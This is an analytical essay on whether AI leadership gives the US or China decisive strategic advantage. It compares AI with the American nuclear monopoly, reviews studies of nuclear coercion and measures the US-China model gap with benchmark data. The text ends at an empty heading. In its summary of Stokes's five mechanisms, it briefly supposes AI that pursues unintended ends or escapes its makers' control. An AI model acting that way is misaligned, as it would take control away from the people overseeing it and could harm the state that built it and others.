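# Whether US-China competition in AI decides strategic advantage, compared with nuclear, quantum and cyber capabilities

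## The claim that AI leadership decides national power

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat AI as a source of national strength. Many officials, executives and analysts believe that the country leading in AI will lead the world. They often name quantum technology and cyber capabilities alongside AI. Quantum technology uses the physics of very small particles to compute, measure and communicate, and a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects today's data. Cyber capabilities are the means to enter, spy on and disable other people's computer networks, and to defend one's own. Nuclear weapons are the usual standard of comparison for all three because they changed relations among the great powers within a few years of their invention.

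The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the state that leads in AI dominates the others, whose factories, armies and alliances cannot make up the difference. In the weak form, AI is one large source of strength among several. A government that believes the strong form should spend almost any amount for a lead of a few months, while one that believes the weak form might sensibly spend some of that money on submarines or power stations. Writers mix the two. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the advisory firm American Global Strategies, calls AI "a key lever of geopolitical power" in one section and titles the next "National Power Depends on Winning the AI Race".

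### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a status it can lose within months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Many leaders of frontier laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably as data and computing power grow. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, though he adds that it "is not a given".

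A strategic advantage is a capability that lets a state obtain outcomes from rivals that it could not otherwise obtain. A country whose AI models top every test has only a technological lead if its rivals behave as they did before. A decisive strategic advantage is large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, whatever they do in response. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set the threshold at advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Conquest is the obvious route, but the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* explores another, in which the leading country develops AGI and then outgrows everyone else without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

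Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs its benefit. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) also describes deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by ensuring that the attacker would gain little from it. Compellence means using threats to make a rival do something or give something up. It is usually harder than deterrence because the rival has to back down publicly, whereas a deterred state can claim it never planned to attack.

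Taiwan illustrates the gap between technological leadership and national power. In *DIMET*, an article on that relationship, McGiffin (2025) points out that Taiwan makes 90 percent of the world's most sophisticated microchips, a "silicon shield" meant to bring the United States to its defence. The chips may help deter an invasion, but they have not made Beijing drop its claim to the island.

### From Putin's remark to government policy

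Vladimir Putin gave the best-known version of the strong form of this claim. In a "science lesson" for students at the start of the school year, on 1 September 2017, he said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, 2017). He also said, in a less often quoted part of the lesson, that a monopoly on the technology would be undesirable, according to Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017). *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) describes the remark as bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics".

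Two months earlier, China's cabinet, the State Council, had issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which opens by giving its aims as seizing major strategic opportunities and building a "first-mover advantage" in AI. According to China Justice Observer's (2017) summary, China would keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in theory, technology and applications by 2030. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, note that China's technology giants had invested heavily well before the government set any targets. The government's goals rest on the assumption that being first brings an advantage, which is a much smaller claim than Putin's.

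American writers often attribute the strong form of the claim to Beijing anyway. American Global Strategies, for example, says the Chinese Communist Party believes winning in AI would put China in a position to supplant the United States. The Chinese record on AGI in particular is hard to interpret. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the Chinese term for AGI could safely be read as just "general-purpose AI" in 2017, whereas the latest Five-Year Plan names AGI separately from general-purpose large models. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* concludes that Beijing now sees AGI as a means to international power as well as to modernisation at home.

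US officials make the claim in different forms. President Trump's AI Action Plan, which American Global Strategies quotes with approval, states that the country with the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies named AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" in March 2026. The same week, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told a House committee that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, which is also the target year in Beijing's own plan.

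The White House strategy of August 2026 is more restrained about AI. It lists AI and autonomy as one of twelve enabling technologies, alongside hypersonic missiles, nuclear energy and satellite navigation. It names three priority areas for battlefield dominance and seeks "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space but only "competitive advantage" in AI, which is the weak form of the claim. The strategy still treats the strong form as a possibility worth preparing for. It says that AGI "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats" and that the timing and security implications remain uncertain.

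### AI, quantum and cyber as a set

Statements about AI leadership very often mention quantum technology too, and cyber almost as often. In his national cyber strategy of March 2026, Trump pledged to "sustain superiority" in AI and in post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature methods designed to withstand attack by quantum computers, according to Computer Weekly. The consultant Chuck Brooks, in *Quantum & AI at the Forefront*, writes that AI and quantum science "will define the next era" of American security and global leadership. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, said early developers of quantum computers would have "an extraordinary technological advantage" in breaking current encryption, and warned that AI would speed up both cyber attackers and defenders.

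The formula groups capabilities at very different stages of development. Armed forces already use AI to pick targets, and states break into each other's networks every day, but the quantum advantage that Gabbard described depends on machines that nobody has yet demonstrated at the necessary size. The list also varies by author. The 2025 National Security Strategy includes biotechnology where others include cyber, and McGiffin lists robotics, AI, biotechnology, quantum systems, space, hypersonics and cyber.

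McGiffin, a retired US Air Force colonel, makes the case for technology in general. American officers learn that national power has four instruments (diplomatic, informational, military and economic, or DIME), and he wants to add technology as a fifth. He distinguishes "states with technology", which buy what they need off the shelf, from "technological states", which invest heavily in research and build their policy and power around the results. He thinks only technological states can shape global markets and deter or defend with advanced weapons, and he calls technological dominance the foundation of every other instrument of power. He therefore holds something like the strong form of the claim about technology as a whole, but the weak form about AI, which is one of the technologies he lists. His categories are also partly circular. A country counts as a technological state because it already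 turns technology into power, so the label doesn't explain how it does so.

### The case for dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explains how AI leadership could decide national power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would do military research so quickly that a century of advances would arrive in less than a decade. He expects hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's forces, swarms of autonomous drones, new weapons of mass destruction, and missile defences good enough to undermine deterrence. He also expects robots to automate labour. Economic growth could then reach tens of percent a year, he argues, and within a decade at most the leading country's economy would dwarf its rivals'.

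The argument that a lead of months could matter so much depends on speed. If a hundred years of progress fit into ten, a state one year behind would face weapons a decade better than its own. The strong form of the claim therefore requires that AI speed up weapons research tenfold, even though states must still test and manufacture the weapons.

History lends the claim some support. The usual analogy, which appears in AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, is that Britain's steam engines and mechanised looms led to the worldwide spread of British law, language and institutions. But Britain kept its industrial lead for decades and had a navy and an empire to use it with. American Global Strategies concedes that nuclear weapons, precision-guided munitions and cyberspace each opened only "temporary windows of advantage", but argues that AI will be different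 because it works in every sector at once. That breadth makes the possible gains larger, but it doesn't obviously make them last longer.

*The AI Fault Line* (2025), from the National Defense University, which educates senior US officers, goes further. It claims the nation that leads in combining quantum technology with AI will win future conflicts and "define the rules of global order in the 21st century". Yet much of the programme it proposes concerns faster weapons purchasing, retraining and closer work with allies, which would be less urgent if a technological lead were enough to win wars.

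Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the most detailed recent case for a lead in *2028* (2026). It argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to "alter the balance of power among nations", and describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its controls on advanced chips and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models through mass querying. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing. In the second, Washington has not acted, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic sells frontier models and would gain commercially from some of the policies it recommends, so its premises deserve careful checking. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding likens the company's confidence in those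 premises to religious dogma.

Anthropic's position still falls slightly short of the strong form. The company rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and describes a contest on four fronts: the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability through the economic change. It ranks capability first. But in its second scenario, the balance of power shifts toward China even though the United States still has the better models, because China adopts slightly worse ones faster in its economy and armed forces. The strong form rules out such a shift.

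### Why AGI might not convert into dominance

Jacob Stokes answers the strong form on ground that favours it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which he wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, starts from a world where AGI exists or is about to. Even there, he argues, building AGI would not "automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence. The AGI would have to be capable of specific valuable tasks, and cost-effective at them compared with the other ways of getting them done. Sometimes the conversion could prove unworkable. Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

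1. faster economic growth and the ability to produce more;
2. a tighter hold on the information that people around the world receive;
3. military capabilities that did not exist before;
4. AI that, on a large scale, pursues ends its makers did not intend (misalignment) or escapes their control;
5. downstream political effects.

A state can lose power through some of these as well as gain it. Losing control of an AGI could hurt the country that built it, perhaps along with everyone else. Political effects could strengthen or weaken a state, and Stokes wants programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society because he fears for cohesion at home and abroad. He also doubts that China is racing for AGI as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley is. He finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not its "North Star".

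Stokes divides the future into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it alone, and both have it. Dominance would have to come from the third phase, so it depends heavily on how long that phase lasts and whether anyone can tell it has begun. Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved.

An advocate of the strong form could fairly reply that Stokes reasons about AI at human level, while Aschenbrenner reasons about AI far beyond it. A superintelligence might do the converting itself, by working out which applications are worthwhile and designing the factories to build them. That would reduce the friction Stokes describes, though probably not eliminate it, since factories would still need land, power and minerals, and armies would still need time to retrain. Nobody has tested this, and Stokes calls his own method "informed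 speculation". For today's systems, his argument looks stronger. The economic writer Sebastian Mallaby reaches a similar view by different reasoning, suggesting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that the contest may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

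### Four questions to ask of any technology

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, thinks nuclear weapons, the first comparison strategists make for AGI, are a misleading one. He expects AGI to follow the path of other "non-kinetic" technologies, which do not work by physical force. Comparing technologies is easier if we ask the same questions about each. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a marginal edge in models would become military domination. A decisive strategic advantage requires favourable answers to all four questions, while an ordinary advantage is possible even if one or two answers are unfavourable.

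A lead matters to the extent that it changes what rivals do. A small lead in a weapon that decides battles can matter more than a huge lead in a technology that armies and firms barely use.

A lead in AI could be much shorter than the US nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949, or much longer if AI improves itself. Experts disagree sharply about how long it would last. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations survey of more than 350 people, found that 46 percent expected only two or three actors to be able to develop frontier models in 2035, while 54 percent expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to do so. Only 10 percent gave answers near the middle of the scale.

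Rivals need not copy a technology to counter it. The White House strategy gives the example of America's nuclear forces, which consist of submarines hidden in the oceans, missiles spread over a vast territory, and bombers. An enemy would have to defeat all three at once, so no single breakthrough would be enough. Rivals can also steal a technology or try to stop its development, and Stokes advises Washington to prepare for both in case China gets close to AGI first.

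An AI lead that protects a country from attack is worth having, but to decide who leads the world, it would also have to let that country force concessions from others. American Global Strategies expects countries that fall behind to depend on foreign AI and become "vulnerable to coercion". That threat is strong against a state with no AI industry of its own, but much weaker against China, which trains its own models and has nuclear weapons.

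## What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from its first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. No other modern state has held such a powerful weapon alone, so those years are the best historical test of the strong form of the claim about AI. The Soviet Union, the main US rival, conceded very little in that time, even though the bomb plainly worked and the Soviets had no comparable weapon and had just lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War.

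### A small arsenal

Few people knew how many bombs there were. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives the answer year by year:

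| Year | Bombs in stockpile | Combined power (megatons of TNT) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan surrenders |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | Talks on international control fail |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | Moscow tightens its hold on Eastern Europe |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | Communists take power in Prague; Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | Blockade ends; first Soviet test |
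| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | Korean War begins |

In the spring of 1947 the American stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949, five months before the Soviet test. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) estimates that the United States has produced about 66,500 nuclear weapons since 1945. Only 179 of these had entered the stockpile by the end of 1949.

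The United States was also limited in how it could deliver the early bombs, which were so heavy that only large bombers could carry them. For most of the period, that meant the propeller-driven B-29, flying from bases overseas. A B-29 had reached Hiroshima unopposed because Japan's air defences had largely collapsed. Soviet defenders would have been watching for B-29s, and by the late 1940s they were getting jet fighters that could easily catch them.

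### What Washington got and what it didn't

Japan's surrender is the monopoly's one clear success at compellence. After Hiroshima, President Truman warned that more atomic bombs would follow unless Japan surrendered, and within days it did. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count this as a successful nuclear threat and attribute its success to surprise, since Japan's leaders had chosen to fight on without knowing that such a weapon existed and suddenly had to account for it. They don't treat the bomb as the only cause. Japan was already losing badly, the Soviet Union declared war on it two days after Hiroshima, and the United States had just used the weapon, so nobody could dismiss the threat as a bluff. This combination of circumstances never occurred again.

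The American nuclear monopoly changed almost nothing in Eastern Europe. Soviet troops stayed, and communist governments took control from Poland to Bulgaria. Czechoslovakia's communists seized power in February 1948, while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. Washington protested but did not threaten war.

The bomb gave Washington something to bargain with. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new UN commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage dangerous atomic work everywhere. No state would be able to veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. A few days later the Soviet Union answered with the Gromyko Plan, which would ban the bombs before setting up controls. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that by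 the middle of that year the US administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement. The talks had failed by December, and they call the failure "overdetermined", since mistrust had been growing since early 1945 and the two states' interests conflicted around the world. The monopoly was also an obstacle, because Baruch's plan required Moscow to stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. As the stronger side, the United States had little reason to disarm first.

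The Berlin blockade tested the monopoly more directly. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. The United States sent B-29s to Britain as a signal and supplied the city by air for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Downes and Glaser class the American nuclear signal as deterrence, because it was meant to stop the Soviets from going further. It may have worked, since Soviet fighters did not shoot down the transport planes, though Stalin had his own reasons to avoid a war. The monopoly had not stopped him from starting the blockade, and the airlift defeated it by keeping the city supplied with coal and flour.

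The attacks on Japan shortened the monopoly. They led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb project and Britain to restart one, as Zaidi and Dafoe note.

### Could the monopoly have been decisive?

Some people at the time thought Washington was wasting its monopoly. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own. "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" he is supposed to have said. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy or face war. Both men reasoned that the Soviet bomb was coming and that a war afterwards would be far worse, so the United States should act while it still had the monopoly.

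Militarily, the American nuclear monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage. In September 1945, about a month after Hiroshima, the US Army Air Forces wanted at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, according to a document with a map of the Soviet Union attached. The stockpile passed the minimum only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and the ideal in 1952. When the Berlin blockade began, the United States had no more than 50 bombs, and it was uncertain how many of its bombers would have got through. An attack could have killed an enormous number of people and still left the Soviet army able to invade Western Europe. Some of the Soviet nuclear programme was also in places that American planners could not have found.

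An ultimatum might have needed fewer bombs. The Soviet leadership, like most American senators, had to guess the size of the arsenal, so the United States could have bluffed. But Stalin would have had to believe that Truman would start another world war, and kill millions of civilians, over a refusal to sign a treaty. If Stalin had refused, Truman would have faced the same shortage of bombs.

Advocates of preventive war could fairly reply that American superiority was probably more useful just after the monopoly than during it, since at the end of 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union had only a handful. By then, however, the United States was fighting in Korea, and the advantage brought no quick victory there. Truman said in November 1950 that his government was considering nuclear weapons, a statement that Downes and Glaser describe as "hastily retracted". During the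 monopoly, nobody knew when it would end. Some American planners had expected the Soviet Union to need ten or twenty years to build a bomb, which would have given the government little reason to risk war in 1948.

### Do nuclear weapons help states compel?

The years of monopoly are a single case, so political scientists have studied many crises together. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) analyzed 210 compellent threats that states made between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, and other challengers 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. After they accounted for the stakes, the conventional balance and other factors, the predicted rates were 29 percent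 for nuclear challengers and 41 percent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to taking things. A bomb can destroy a disputed city but cannot occupy it, and using one would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. The challenger's own survival is rarely at stake, so the target doubts that the challenger would accept these consequences. Iran kept its American hostages from 1979 to 1981 despite the US arsenal, and the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden.

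*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) reached a more favourable conclusion about large arsenals. Kroenig treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of a war that neither wants until one backs down. The state that would suffer less in such a war can bear more risk, so it should win more often. He tested this on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. By his count, the side with more weapons achieved its basic goals 53 percent of the time, and the side with fewer did so 15 percent of the time.

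In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, part of an online exchange, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) objected that Kroenig had turned 20 crises into 52 observations by splitting them into pairs of states and entering each pair twice, once from each side. They also criticised his treatment of allies. The Soviet Union prevailed in the 1961 Berlin crisis although the United States had more weapons, which ought to count against his theory. Kroenig paired the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France, as if neither had American protection, and so got four observations in favour of his theory. Other cases involved no coercion. For example, he scored the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over Moscow, although Washington had demanded nothing from the Soviets and they had conceded nothing.

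Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, replied that counting each participant separately is standard practice, because both sides can achieve their goals or both can fail. Allies do not always act together either, as when the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw during the Suez crisis of 1956. He also reported that his result held when he removed states under another state's nuclear protection.

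Kroenig (2013) criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's data and called their results "bizarre", because some of their statistical models implied that a state is better at coercion when it has fewer weapons of any kind. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that weak states often have good reasons to resist strong ones, such as protecting their reputation, and that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the findings are comfortable.

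On the narrower question of superiority, Kroenig has the weaker case. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran his analysis and corrected a coding error that had made the result look more certain than it was. They then applied a stricter method for small samples. The probability of seeing so strong a link between superiority and success in crises by chance rose from 0.3 percent to about 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent limit. When they dropped Britain and France, the link was no longer statistically significant even under the more lenient correction. They found that success was instead associated with a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. But they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises, and this applies to their own finding too.

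Neither data set contains much evidence about 1945 to 1949. In all 20 of Kroenig's crises, both sides had nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann leave out demands between states already at war, which excludes Japan, and the earliest American threat of the nuclear age on their list dates from 1961. By their criteria, the United States never backed a peacetime demand with a military threat while it had the monopoly.

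Both approaches could also miss concessions that states made before any crisis began. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, argue that a vastly weaker state will usually give way early, so those that don't are unusually determined. They find that nuclear superiority is associated with victory only when the two sides' arsenals are similar in size. Downes and Glaser doubt that many concessions have been missed, because one worth a nuclear threat would be large enough to notice, and they know of none.

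Downes and Glaser's more basic criticism is that most of the cases on both sides of the debate contain no nuclear threat. They find one in only 6 of the 50 pairings with a nuclear-armed challenger in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. In their own search, they found ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded: against Japan in 1945, over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. Ten cases are too few to establish a success rate, but three plausible successes are enough to reject the idea that nuclear compellence never works. It seems to work when the challenger cares enormously about the outcome or the target hasn't seen the threat coming, and having better technology doesn't guarantee either condition.

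### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI resembles the early atomic bomb in several ways that matter for national power. The science is moving quickly, governments expect AI to change the military balance, and a leader's success gives rivals a reason to hurry. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) takes the comparison furthest. It credits the bomb with giving the United States "unparalleled international influence", but argues that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever before. It warns that a race to superintelligence could create the same danger or provoke China into attacking the American project.

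Nuclear weapons have a clear threshold, a country's first test, and the United States detected the Soviet one within weeks. AI improves gradually, and no single test would prove to a rival that the balance had changed. According to AI Frontiers, intelligence agencies could spot a superintelligence project by its electricity use and the movements of its researchers. Those signs might reveal the project, but not how well it was going. A leader that wanted to use AI for compellence would have to demonstrate what it had, which could help the rival copy or counter it. A sudden demonstration would also come closest to the conditions under which the threat to Japan worked.

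The difference in purpose between nuclear weapons and AI matters even more. A nuclear weapon's main use is mass destruction, so threats to use one are often unbelievable. AI can improve factories, intelligence work and conventional forces, and a state can use it in all these ways without risking its survival. Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons for doubting nuclear threats therefore apply poorly to AI, and the nuclear record may understate what an AI lead could do. But AI that strengthens conventional forces would bring conventional advantages, which are also limited. Kroenig, who takes the more optimistic side in the nuclear debate, found that conventional superiority generally helps states in crises, but that this effect disappears when both sides have nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do.

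Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI, much of the science is public and the barriers to entry are lower. The bomb also depended on enriched uranium or plutonium, which took huge plants to make. The shortage of these materials slowed the Soviet Union, but it also kept the American arsenal small for most of the monopoly. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which limit how many copies of a model can run. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so a country with large data centres could put a new system to work in weeks. A short lead could therefore be more usable in AI than in nuclear weapons. It could also be easier to lose to theft, since a country that stole a bomb design in 1945 still needed plutonium, while one that steals a trained model needs only enough chips to run it.

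Zaidi and Dafoe also note that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a state has a secure second strike, whereas AI has no obvious plateau. This is the best reason to think that an AI lead could matter more than the nuclear monopoly did. But the United States starts from a less favourable position than in 1945. The Soviet Union conceded little to American pressure even when it had no nuclear weapons. China has hundreds, and unless AI can find and destroy them, the United States would be using its AI lead against a rival that can retaliate.

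## How far the United States leads China in AI

By most careful measures, the best publicly available American models are four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Some well-informed people say the gap has almost closed, and a few say it has gone, usually because they are judging the same models by different tests.

### Measuring the lag in months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has data on the gap since 2023. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, using statistics from exam marking. Models earn more credit for passing harder tests, and Epoch works out how hard each test is from the results of all the models that took it. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

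Every model that topped Epoch's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months. Epoch measures the lag by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last time the best American model was no better. The lag was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

The table lists several American models that were the best in the world when they came out, each with the first Chinese model to score higher. The scores are from Epoch AI as of 1 September 2026.

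| American model | Released | First Chinese model to pass it | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 |
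| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | none by 1 September | | at least 6 |

Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, so the lag in any single row could be off by a couple of months. The lag has shrunk somewhat since o3, but it isn't falling steadily towards zero.

A month of lag also represents more progress than it used to. As the blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3*, "the months are denser now". The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. The rate for earlier kinds of model was 6 points a year. A country six months behind in 2026 is therefore missing more than twice as much progress as one six months behind in 2023.

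### Why eight points can mean four months

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is nearly a comparison of the two countries. Between January and May 2026, Epoch found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months.

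Those two numbers seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

Most of the difference comes from a generous rule for what counts as catching up. Epoch's scores are estimates, so it recalculates the whole index many times on random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. The lag therefore ends when the closed model is no longer clearly better. If Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag would be six months.

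The remaining month probably comes from uneven progress at the frontier. The top score rose by almost seven points between December 2025 and April 2026, faster than the trend. Epoch also counts from the last day that a matched closed model was still the best, rather than from the day it was released.

Six months is the better estimate of how long ago the United States had a model as good as China's current best. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

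### Why percentages say little

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, described the gap as "effectively closed". It put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*.

That percentage comes from Arena, a website where people read two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464, a difference of 39. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. The chance that the leader wins is therefore

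1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

or 56 votes in every hundred. That is a real lead and a small one.

The 2.7 percent figure is 39 divided by 1,464, and it is almost meaningless because only differences between ratings matter in this system. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions of votes would stay the same, but the figure would fall to 1.6 percent.

Other percentages have similar problems. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and a record-low 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure for March was already lower. China Daily is a state newspaper and has an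 incentive to report a small gap. A falling percentage from one source is decent evidence that the gap is narrowing on that source's test, but it can't be converted into months or compared with another source's percentage.

Arena also measures only what its users can judge. Most people can tell which of two emails reads better, but few can spot a hidden fault when comparing two long computer programs. If the models differ most on very hard work, user votes will miss much of the difference.

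### The US government's test

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek is the Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable R1 model had surprised many observers a year earlier.

CAISI tested the models on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Like Epoch, it gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

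DeepSeek's own results looked much better. They put V4 level with American models about two months old, while CAISI matched it with GPT-5, then eight months old. The choice of tests explains most of this:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
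| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models score close to the maximum on the tests in the first two rows, so a comparison based on such tests would show almost no gap.

CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, and outsiders can't check its private tests, so some scepticism is fair. But private tests are useful because a laboratory can train its models on public ones, deliberately or by accident. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA to make sure it was running the model properly.

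The objection about weights is harder to answer. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only new test of abstract reasoning, so one set of puzzles strongly influenced the result. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could give those fields more weight and find a much shorter lag in the same data.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had ranked its own model between two American ones from April and May. Part of the apparent improvement since DeepSeek V4 may come from CAISI leaving ARC-AGI-2 out of the tests this time. On PortBench, the private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, slightly below DeepSeek V4.

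### Kimi K3 and the reports of a widening gap

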